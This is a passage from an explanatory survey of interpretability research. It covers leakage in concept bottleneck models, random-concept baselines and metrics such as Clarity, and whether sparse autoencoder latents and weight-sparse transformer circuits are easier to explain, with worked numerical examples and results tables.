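Here y is the class, c the yes-or-no answers, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the red-wing example, the answer "yes" leaves two equally likely species, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

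*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts, as when a "red wing" score also indicates whether the bird has a crest. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage about other concepts even in a model that had labels for all three of its independent concepts. Each concept's score ranked an example with one of the other concepts above an example without it about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a score that carried no information about that other concept.

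An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the class. A model that used the unrounded scores was still highly accurate, and rounding them lowered its accuracy to about 50 percent, as expected for unrelated concepts.

Rounding doesn't remove every kind of leakage, however. If the detector gave species B a score of 0.45, rounding would turn it into "no red wing", which is wrong but still identifies the species. Rounded answers can also help the model without meaning anything to people. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with random ones, each recording only which side of a random boundary an image fell on. With 100 of these, a network classified digits as odd or even with 78 percent accuracy using the rounded answers and 92 percent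 using the scores. A similar network that used the original pixels was 99 percent accurate.

### Why random concepts can match the original accuracy

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that random concepts can lose nothing at all if there are enough of them. The proof concerns a network whose backbone, the part before the decision layer, turns each photograph into n features, z. An ordinary decision layer turns these into class scores, Vz + b. Now suppose that K "concept" scores, r, are just random weighted sums of the features:

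r = Wz

W is a table of random numbers with K rows and n columns. If K = n, it has an inverse unless one row is an exact combination of the others, which has probability zero when the numbers come from a bell curve. The features are then z = W⁻¹r, so

Vz + b = (VW⁻¹)r + b

A dense decision layer with weights VW⁻¹ therefore gives exactly the same class scores as the original network. When there are more concepts than features, a table W⁺ for which W⁺W is the identity can replace W⁻¹.

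For example, take two features and these two random concepts:

r₁ = z₁ + 2z₂

r₂ = 3z₁ + z₂

If the original score for a class is 5z₁, the new decision layer can compute it as 2r₂ − r₁. If we named r₁ "long beak" and r₂ "webbed feet", the explanation would give webbed feet a weight of +2 and a long beak a weight of −1. The model would be as accurate as before, although neither name has anything to do with the photographs.

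With fewer concepts than features, some of the original calculation is usually lost. K random directions capture, on average, a share K/n of the squared length of a class's weight vector, w. Srivastava and colleagues use this to show that the average squared error in the class score is at most

λ(1 − K/n)‖w‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features and 256 random concepts, the limit is half of what it would be with no concepts. The accuracy may recover sooner than the scores do, because the correct class only has to come out highest.

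### Allowing only a few concepts per class

Undoing the random mixture usually requires all the concepts. If the class in the two-feature example could use only r₂, the result, 2r₂ = 6z₁ + 2z₂, would include the irrelevant second feature. With 512 features, five random concepts chosen in advance capture on average about 1 percent of the squared length of a weight vector. A sparse fit does better because it can pick the best five from hundreds, but it still can't recover the original calculation.

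Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models with the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. They chose five for their main test because people can easily inspect that many. The table gives accuracy in percent for random concepts, the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, and VLG-CBM, the method Srivastava and colleagues developed.

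| Backbone and photographs | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-18 trained on birds, birds | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

Limiting the number of concepts per class lowers the score of random concepts. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they scored 41.5 percent when limited to five per class, compared with an average of 62.0 percent across six limits from 5 to 30.

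The last row is an important exception, because five random concepts per class were enough to identify 68.9 percent of the birds. That is more than with the label-free concepts and not far below the original network's 76.7 percent. That network had already learned to separate the same 200 species, so its features probably group the photographs by species, and even a few random sums of them can tell many species apart. High accuracy with few concepts therefore doesn't prove that the concepts match their names.

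A low limit on the number of weights per class makes a short list of concepts more complete. Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 49 percent for the label-free model, 81 percent for the LaBo method, 98 percent for LM4CV and 0.12 percent for VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM's researchers had already limited it to an average of five weights per class, so there was little left to remove and its short lists match its calculations.

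### Counting the concepts behind one decision

A limit on the number of weights can be too strict when there are few classes. With three classes and an average of five weights each, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. But photographs of one class can look very different, such as a peeled pineapple and a pineapple in a field, and each kind may need its own concepts.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* proposes a measure called the number of contributing concepts. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. For each photograph and class, the measure counts the fewest concepts that together supply a chosen share of the total contribution, usually 95 percent. These counts are then averaged over all photographs and classes.

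The table gives a worked example for one photograph of a cardinal with two possible classes. The scores are standardised, so a negative score means the concept is less evident than average.

| Concept | Score | Cardinal: weight | Cardinal: contribution | Blue jay: weight | Blue jay: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 2 | 4 | 8 | −3 | 6 |
| Crest | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Black face | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
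| Long tail | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The cardinal has three nonzero weights and the blue jay has four, so the number of effective concepts is the average, 3.5. The red wing and the crest together contribute 10 out of 10.2 (98 percent) for the cardinal and 7 out of 7.2 (97 percent) for the blue jay. These two concepts are enough to reach the required share for both birds, so the number of contributing concepts for this photograph is 2. If the required share were 100 percent, the number of contributing concepts would also be 3.5.

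The remaining 5 percent can still matter when a decision is close. If two classes score 10.0 and 9.8, concepts omitted from the explanation that contribute 0.5 can determine which class the model predicts.

The same paper introduces M-CBM, a method that takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the backbone's features and uses the language model GPT-4.1 to name them. With an average of five contributing concepts, M-CBM correctly identified 73.7 percent of birds and 72.2 percent of ImageNet photographs. The original networks scored 76.7 and 76.2 percent, and the label-free method scored 58.1 and 62.2 percent. With five effective concepts instead, M-CBM's accuracy fell to 72.5 and 71.2 percent.

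### When a concept is the class under another name

The M-CBM researchers also found a form of leakage in VLG-CBM that limiting the number of concepts hardly affects. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to label its training photographs, but has it look only for the concepts listed for each photograph's class. If "short stout bill" is listed for just one species, only photographs of that species can get the label, so a network that learns to predict the label has more or less learned to recognize the species.

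To test this, the researchers replaced every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and ran the method again. Even with random names, the method nearly matched the original network on the bird photographs with only about 1.5 contributing concepts. When they ran the detector for every concept on every photograph, accuracy dropped for both real and random names, and real names did only slightly better when few concepts contributed.

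M-CBM did better with real names than with random ones when three to five concepts contributed, but with about ten or more, it performed similarly with either. Even with random names, it was far more accurate than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that controlling the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage.

The M-CBM researchers' comparison of explanations includes an extreme example from a different method. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for general web images, then named each latent after the English word closest to it in CLIP. When the M-CBM researchers applied this method to a photograph of a melanoma, it gave the right diagnosis, but with only 17 percent confidence among seven classes. The explanation listed "magnesium" and "ted", and the other 4,094 concepts together contributed almost nothing.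 This explanation is very short but useless to a doctor. Skin images are very different from the web images used to train the autoencoder, so this is a hard case for the method. Rao and colleagues note that sparsity does not guarantee that latents correspond to human concepts.

### Accurate and sparse but wrong about the concepts

Panousis and Marcos argue that a bottleneck model can be accurate and sparse while relying on concepts that aren't in the picture. Their measure, Clarity, combines three figures, each between 0 and 1:

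- sparsity, S, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image;
- precision, P, the share of active concepts that are present according to human labels;
- accuracy, A, the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of the figures is low. The table shows results for bird photographs with 312 possible attributes, and the first three figures are percentages. Three of the models get their concept scores from CLIP, while the fourth uses detectors trained on human labels.

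| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, penalty on number of active concepts | 83.2 | 83.7 | 15.3 | 0.33 |
| CLIP, learned probability for each concept | 76.4 | 95.6 | 18.2 | 0.38 |
| Label-free | 70.1 | 96.2 | 16.9 | 0.35 |
| Trained detectors, learned probability | 77.5 | 96.6 | 53.8 | 0.72 |

The first model is the most accurate, but only about eight of its roughly 51 active concepts per bird are correct. An ordinary average of the three figures would be 0.61 for this model and 0.76 for the last, so the difference in precision would be much less visible.

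CLIP is a poor detector of these attributes. The larger of the two versions tested ranked a bird with an attribute above one without it only 56.5 percent of the time, little better than chance. The models could still classify most of the birds, probably because of how they select concepts. The part that switches concepts on and off uses CLIP's full description of the image, and Panousis and Marcos trained it only to help predict the species. The pattern of active concepts can therefore identify the species even if the concepts' names don't describe the bird.

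Plain accuracy on the concepts largely does not reveal the problem, and Debole and colleagues avoid using it for rare concepts. In tests with a smaller version of CLIP, one model had a precision of 18 percent, yet 88.2 percent of its yes-or-no answers were correct. Another had a precision of 53 percent, and 90.1 percent of its answers were correct.

Clarity requires human labels for every image, and those labels can be wrong. In the bird dataset, a single non-expert labelled each attribute, and some distinctions, such as between a red and a rufous belly, are subjective. One published comparison is also uncertain. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has a Clarity of 0.63 in the paper, but its published accuracy, sparsity and precision give 0.71, almost the same as the best model's score.

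Clarity, the combined measure, correlated with people's trust in the eight models (r = 0.97) only slightly more closely than precision alone did. The difference is too small to show that clarity is the better measure.

Clarity also doesn't detect every kind of leakage. The red-wing model would do well on it, since the wing is red and the model always predicts the right species. Precision depends only on whether an active concept is present, while the leakage here is in the size of the concept's score.

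### Checking what the concepts mean

Sparsity makes it possible to list all or nearly all of the concepts that enter a decision, but an analyst still has to check that each score reflects the concept it is named after.

Rerunning a method with random concept names is a useful first check because it doesn't require human labels. If accuracy hardly changes with the same number of concepts, the names are not evidence of how the model works. Comparing how well the concept scores and their rounded versions predict the class can also expose leakage. If the unrounded scores predict it much better, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or that an expert may need to divide them into more specific ones.

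Neither check shows whether a particular score responds to its concept. To test this, Panousis and Marcos propose editing images with generative models, as Ramaswamy and colleagues do, but then checking how the concept's score changes. In the red-wing example, the analyst would have to change the patch's size as well as its colour, because its size distinguishes the two species.

Machine-made labels are a weaker substitute for human ones. M-CBM's detectors ranked bird photographs with a concept above those without it 90 percent of the time, but GPT-4.1 had supplied the labels for both training and testing. In a separate test that used the same procedure on the standard bird attributes, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels only 69 percent of the time. Errors in the human labels probably explain some of the disagreement, but a detector can match how GPT-4.1 uses a concept's name without matching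 what people mean by it.

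## Are the parts of a sparse language model easier to explain?

The parts of sparse language models are usually easier to explain than the neurons and weights of dense ones, but many still have no clear meaning. Researchers obtain these parts mainly by training a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a finished model's activations as a combination of a few latents, or by weight-sparse training, which produces a new model with most of its connections missing. With either method, the parts in a short explanation of one answer may come from a collection too large for anyone to read in full.

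An analyst using concept-based methods usually started with named concepts, such as "bed", and looked for them in the network. With a sparse language model, people or language models start with the parts and have to work out what each one means.

### Why a neuron can respond to unrelated things

A neuron in a language model often responds to several things with no obvious connection. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences but responded even more strongly to capital letters and numbers. They could not tell what it contributed to the model's answers.

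One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. French text produces the activations (1, 0), questions produce (0, 1) and recipes produce (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then responds to both French and recipes, so someone who looks only at that neuron can't tell which is in the text. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, because a question in French would produce (1, 1), the same pattern as a recipe but stronger.

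A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three directions. It approximates an activation x as a constant plus a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Each v is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of one latent on the current text. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise

‖x̂ − x‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, but it applies to the latents' strengths on each piece of text instead of to a model's weights. Every direction has a length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

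In the example, the autoencoder could reconstruct a recipe by combining the French and question latents, each with a strength of 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.42λ. With a separate latent for recipes, it would need only that one, with a strength of 1 and a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favours one latent per concept over a mixture. But it favours having few active latents whether or not they are meaningful, so a latent need not match any concept that people know.

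### How people rated neurons and latents

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate both kinds of unit in Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million weights. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most, some passages with its activity highlighted, and the predictions that changed most when the researchers switched it off. The raters wrote a description of the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

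| Units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 most important for matching a verb to its subject | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 most important for telling professors from nurses | 36.0 | 81.5 |

A random latent scored 20 points higher than a random neuron, but its score was still only near the middle of the scale. The score of 81.5 is not typical of latents. Many of the latents in that task respond to gendered names and pronouns, which are easy to recognise. The latents for verbs depend on grammar, and Marks and colleagues noticed that raters tended to describe a latent by its topic, such as politics, and overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

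The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in that field. They probably knew what a good latent should look like. Marks and colleagues expect a random sample of people to give more varied ratings. The scores also measure how clear a unit seemed to the raters, not whether their descriptions were correct.

### Removing a bias by reading latents

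In a more practical test, the same researchers used latents to debug a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore learn gender instead of profession. On test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it identified the profession correctly 61.9 percent of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time.

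Marks and colleagues examined the 67 latents with the largest effect on the classifier's answers. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies, and switched those 55 off. The table gives the results in percent. If a classifier ignored gender, its answers would match the person's gender about 50 percent of the time.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender |
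|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Limited to 20 chosen words as concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 |
| Without 55 latents chosen by reading | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 |

The researchers also wanted to select neurons for this task by reading them, as they had done with latents, but they could interpret almost none. They instead chose neurons using gender labels from the balanced data, an advantage the latents did not have, but the result was still worse than with latents.

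It is less clear from this result that other people could do the same, because the people who judged the latents had designed the method and the test, and they worked with only one small model and two professions. The version limited to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", also removed most of the bias without anyone reading latents, though someone had to choose suitable words.

### Recognising a latent without describing it

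In many automatic tests, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the description is bad. A person may also recognise a pattern that is hard to put into words.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents without descriptions, using an odd-one-out test similar to the one for ECO-Concept's highlighted texts. Each question showed four short passages that activated a latent and one that did not. It highlighted the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the fifth. The latents came from autoencoders for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights. These autoencoders use a fixed limit of 32 active latents per token instead of a penalty.

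Two researchers took their own test and picked out the passage that didn't belong 65 percent of the time across 56 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With passages that activated a latent most strongly, they were right 78 percent of the time. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. This is good evidence that many latents follow a pattern an expert can recognise, but the test did not include neurons, so it doesn't measure the advantage over a dense model's units.

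Paulo and Belrose gave the same test to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents in nearly the same order as the human scores (a correlation of 0.85), although people usually scored higher. This supports substituting a language model for people in this test, but not in tests of whether an explanation is useful.

A further test suggests that a latent's meaning can vary with how strongly it activates. The language model Llama 3.1 70B was shown five passages that all activated the same latent and had to find the one that did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, it succeeded 51 percent of the time. If most latents only detected whether a single concept was present, it should have done no better than guessing, which would succeed 20 percent of the time. A name such as "legal text" may therefore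 describe a latent's strongest activations well but its weak ones badly.

One way to test a description of a latent is to replace the latent's real activity with activity predicted from the description. If the description captured everything that mattered, the language model would work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that their own earlier attempt to do this had mostly negative results, so a latent's description can be convincing but too imprecise to replace its real activity.

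### What a latent fails to notice

An analyst can't tell what a latent misses by looking only at the passages that activate it. The top ten images for each unit of the label-free model have the same limitation. If a latent for harmful requests doesn't activate on half of them, an analyst who relied on it to detect such requests would miss that half, however clear the latent's name was.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They tested an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

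Researchers sampled 10,000 latents and could test 2,061 of them. Most of the others activated too rarely or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Of the 1,347 latents with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new examples of their concept. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Interpretability correlated only weakly with sensitivity overall (0.24), so a good description is a poor guide to how reliably a latent detects its concept.

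The new passages might have been bad examples, so Tian and colleagues had people check them without knowing each passage's source. People judged that 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83 percent of real examples. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than to bad passages.

### Few active latents from a huge dictionary

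A sparse autoencoder keeps the number of active latents low for each token, but its full dictionary of latents can be very large. For Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards, Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders, one for the input and one for each of 18 places inside the network. Each had 32,768 latents, for a total of more than 600,000. The average number of latents active per token ranged from 3 to 215 across the autoencoders and totaled nearly 1,900.

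An explanation can still be short because only some of the active latents affect the answer. For the task of matching a verb to its subject, fewer than 100 autoencoder units accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. But this comparison favours the autoencoders because their units include error terms, each of which stands for everything that one autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one place. These terms have no description, and removing some of them severely disrupted the model. In one case, the researchers kept the number of units low enough to label by hand, and the resulting 86 units accounted for only 21 percent of the model's performance.

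A reader has to search the whole dictionary to find out what else the model could do. At one minute per latent, reading a dictionary of a million latents would take more than eight years of full-time work. Automatic descriptions make the search possible, but the reader then depends on their accuracy.

Larger dictionaries do better on some measures and worse on others. Tian and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger dictionaries improve both reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores. In their own tests, however, average sensitivity fell for seven kinds of autoencoder as dictionaries grew. One possible reason is feature absorption. If a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the penalty on a text about algebra is smaller when only the algebra latent activates. The mathematics latent then stays inactive on some mathematical texts, so its name becomes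 misleading.

The size of this effect is hard to judge because the researchers had to exclude 51 percent of the latents from a dictionary of 65,000 and 79 percent from a dictionary of a million. In image models, a short list from a large dictionary can also be useless, as with the melanoma explained by "magnesium" and "ted". A dictionary's contents depend on the text used to train it, so the work of reading one dictionary may not help with reading the next.

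### Training a model with few connections

Autoencoders describe a model's activations but don't change its weights. Even if every latent had a clear meaning, the calculation that turns one set of latents into the next could still involve millions of weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, tried to simplify the calculation itself. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and kept most of the weights at zero.

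After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, so the network couldn't easily spread one concept across many neurons. The researchers also let only about a quarter of the units be active at a time.

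The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. The program learns an on-off switch for every node, where a node is a neuron or another point at which the network reads or writes a number. It tries to keep both the number of nodes left on and the error on the task low. A node that is switched off is held at its average value instead of zero, so it passes on no information about the current text.

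Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. When a sparse and a dense model were about equally good at predicting code, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Part of this difference arises because a sparse model has fewer nonzero weights to count. If four neurons each have ten inputs, a dense network has 40 edges, while a network with one in ten weights nonzero has about four. Still, the small circuits could do the tasks, which removing weights at random would not achieve.

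To check that the network relied on these circuits, the researchers did the reverse, switching off only the circuit and leaving the rest on. Performance on the task dropped severely. A circuit that passes both tests is sufficient and necessary for the task. The tests don't measure whether a person can understand the circuit, and Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability.

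### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

The model has to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the network's first layer, one neuron detects quotes by responding to both single and double opening quotation marks. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

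Several layers later, this information is collected by an attention head, which lets the model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The head multiplies a number at the current position, called the query, by a number at each earlier position, called the key. A higher product gives that earlier position a larger share of attention. The head then averages another set of numbers, the values, weighted by these shares.

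In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the keys and the type neuron supplies the values. The query is always positive, so most of the attention goes to the opening quotation mark. Suppose that there are ten tokens and the product of query and key is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at the other nine. The mark's share of attention is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 0.94

If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 everywhere else, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94. The rest of the circuit only has to turn a positive number into a double mark and a negative number into a single one.

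A reader could work through these steps by hand, which satisfies even Lipton's strict version of simulatability for this one task. However, the circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 edges in total, and the task uses only nine. The researchers also looked at other code and found that some of the nodes had more than one meaning. The explanation therefore covers only what these parts do when the model closes strings.

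Interpreting the circuits also took experts considerable effort. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day, including the time spent removing unnecessary nodes that the pruning program had left in.

### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects every opening bracket and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. A high average indicates a nested list.

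That method can produce the wrong number of closing brackets. Suppose the model writes two when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no more brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model writes only one. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list could make it write two when only one is needed.

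Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence of understanding than the circuit's small number of edges.

But the people making the predictions were the researchers who had just spent a day on the circuit, and they report examples of correct predictions but no success rate. A controlled test would give outsiders a circuit from a sparse or a dense model and compare how often they predicted the output or found a fault. Measuring both matters because people in the experiments with apartment prices could predict a simple model well and still overlook its errors.

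### What the sparse models cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think that better software could reduce the gap but that these models will probably never match the most capable dense ones.

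Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, because those weights can go in more places. The researchers found it difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They also warn that a circuit for a complicated behaviour could be extremely large even in a sparse model.

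They are more hopeful about using sparse models to study dense ones. To do this, they train a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back at each layer. Training rewards both accurate translation and good text prediction when the calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In one test, the code contained a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark to "single" and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test used the difference between "while True", which a colon should follow, and "return True", which a new line should follow. The same kind of change made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. These results are preliminary and cover one hand-picked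 node per task in a four-layer dense model. They suggest that the two models share some parts, but not that a sparse circuit fully describes what the dense model does.

The circuits may also not be fully faithful to the sparse models themselves. Keeping unused nodes at their average value is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test gives them any value they might normally have, which should make no difference if the nodes are irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass such tests.

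### Explaining single weights

A weight may contribute to many tasks, not just the one a circuit describes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters across all kinds of text the model was trained on. They automated the whole process, so the results are not based on people's ratings or circuit size.

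Their program sets one weight to zero and finds the places where the model's predictions change most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, then writes up to 100 candidate rules for these places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then removes it only where the rule applies. If L is the increase in the model's error when the weight is missing everywhere, the program calculates

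recovery = 1 − (increase with the weight kept only where the rule applies) / L

inverse = 1 − (increase with the weight kept only where the rule does not apply) / L

The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose that removing the weight raises the error by 100 units. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 10, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only everywhere else leaves an increase of 85, the inverse is 0.15. The score is then 0.85, above the required 0.75. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would be useless.

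The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is for the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
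| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same design and were trained on the same text. Both models come from Drori's 2026 post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. On the strictest test, the sparse model's rate was about six times higher. The model from Gao and colleagues was trained on Python code, where simple rules about tokens may work better than in ordinary English, so comparing it with Pythia-70M is weaker evidence about sparsity.

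Removing one weight from a dense model usually has very little effect, which makes any rule hard to test. This probably accounts for some of the gap, although the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed.

Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test, even in the sparse models. The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31 percent of weights have a short description, but its results section gives 9.6 and 15.0 percent. The paper also concludes that the "great majority" of weights in these models have explanations, but that count includes the weights that are zero, which don't need an explanation.

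The true share could be higher, because the rules can describe only simple patterns in nearby tokens and can't express meanings such as "a reference to a person". The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though it didn't change the order of the four models. But a weight can pass with a rule that few people would find meaningful. Some rules only test whether the token is in an arbitrary list, such as "th", "ode" or "b". Anyone could apply such a rule, but it gives no reason why these tokens belong together. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

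### Making an existing model's weights sparse

Training a sparse model from the beginning is expensive, and the result is a different model from the one people use. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a cheaper method that starts with an existing dense model. It replaces a table of weights, W, with the product of two tables that consist largely of zeros:

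W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which combines a few inputs into one number and adds multiples of that number to a few outputs. Researchers can switch units on or off to find a circuit, as they do with latents.

Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a model while using few active units. They matched the two replacements so that both preserved the model's predictions about equally well. Their method needed less than 1 percent as much data, and its circuits had fewer edges. It had similar advantages in larger models, including the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5-27B, although there they replaced only one table of weights.

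Counting edges favours a method that limits each unit's connections. When Yan and colleagues split the weights into two dense tables that exactly reproduce the original weights, the circuits needed more edges. This supports their view that the zeros, not the splitting itself, make the circuits smaller.

They also replaced all 48 tables of weights in the main layers of GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model of the same size that they had trained to be sparse. After they adjusted the remaining weights, the converted model predicted text about as well as the trained one, with an error of 3.44 compared with 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training the sparse model, but the smaller figure excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2.

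On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, switching off the sparse-trained model's circuit barely harmed or even improved its performance, so the circuit was not necessary for the task. But this is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because about 68 percent of the weights in this sparse-trained model were zero, compared with more than 99 percent in their sparsest models. The sparse-trained model also had no limit on the number of active units.

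There is less evidence on whether people can understand the units. Yan and colleagues labelled six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers, based on the passages that activated each one most strongly. Four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two concerned grammar and names. The researchers chose the units for their effect on the task before labelling them, so the match with the task is encouraging. But they assigned the labels themselves, and they warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently of the others.
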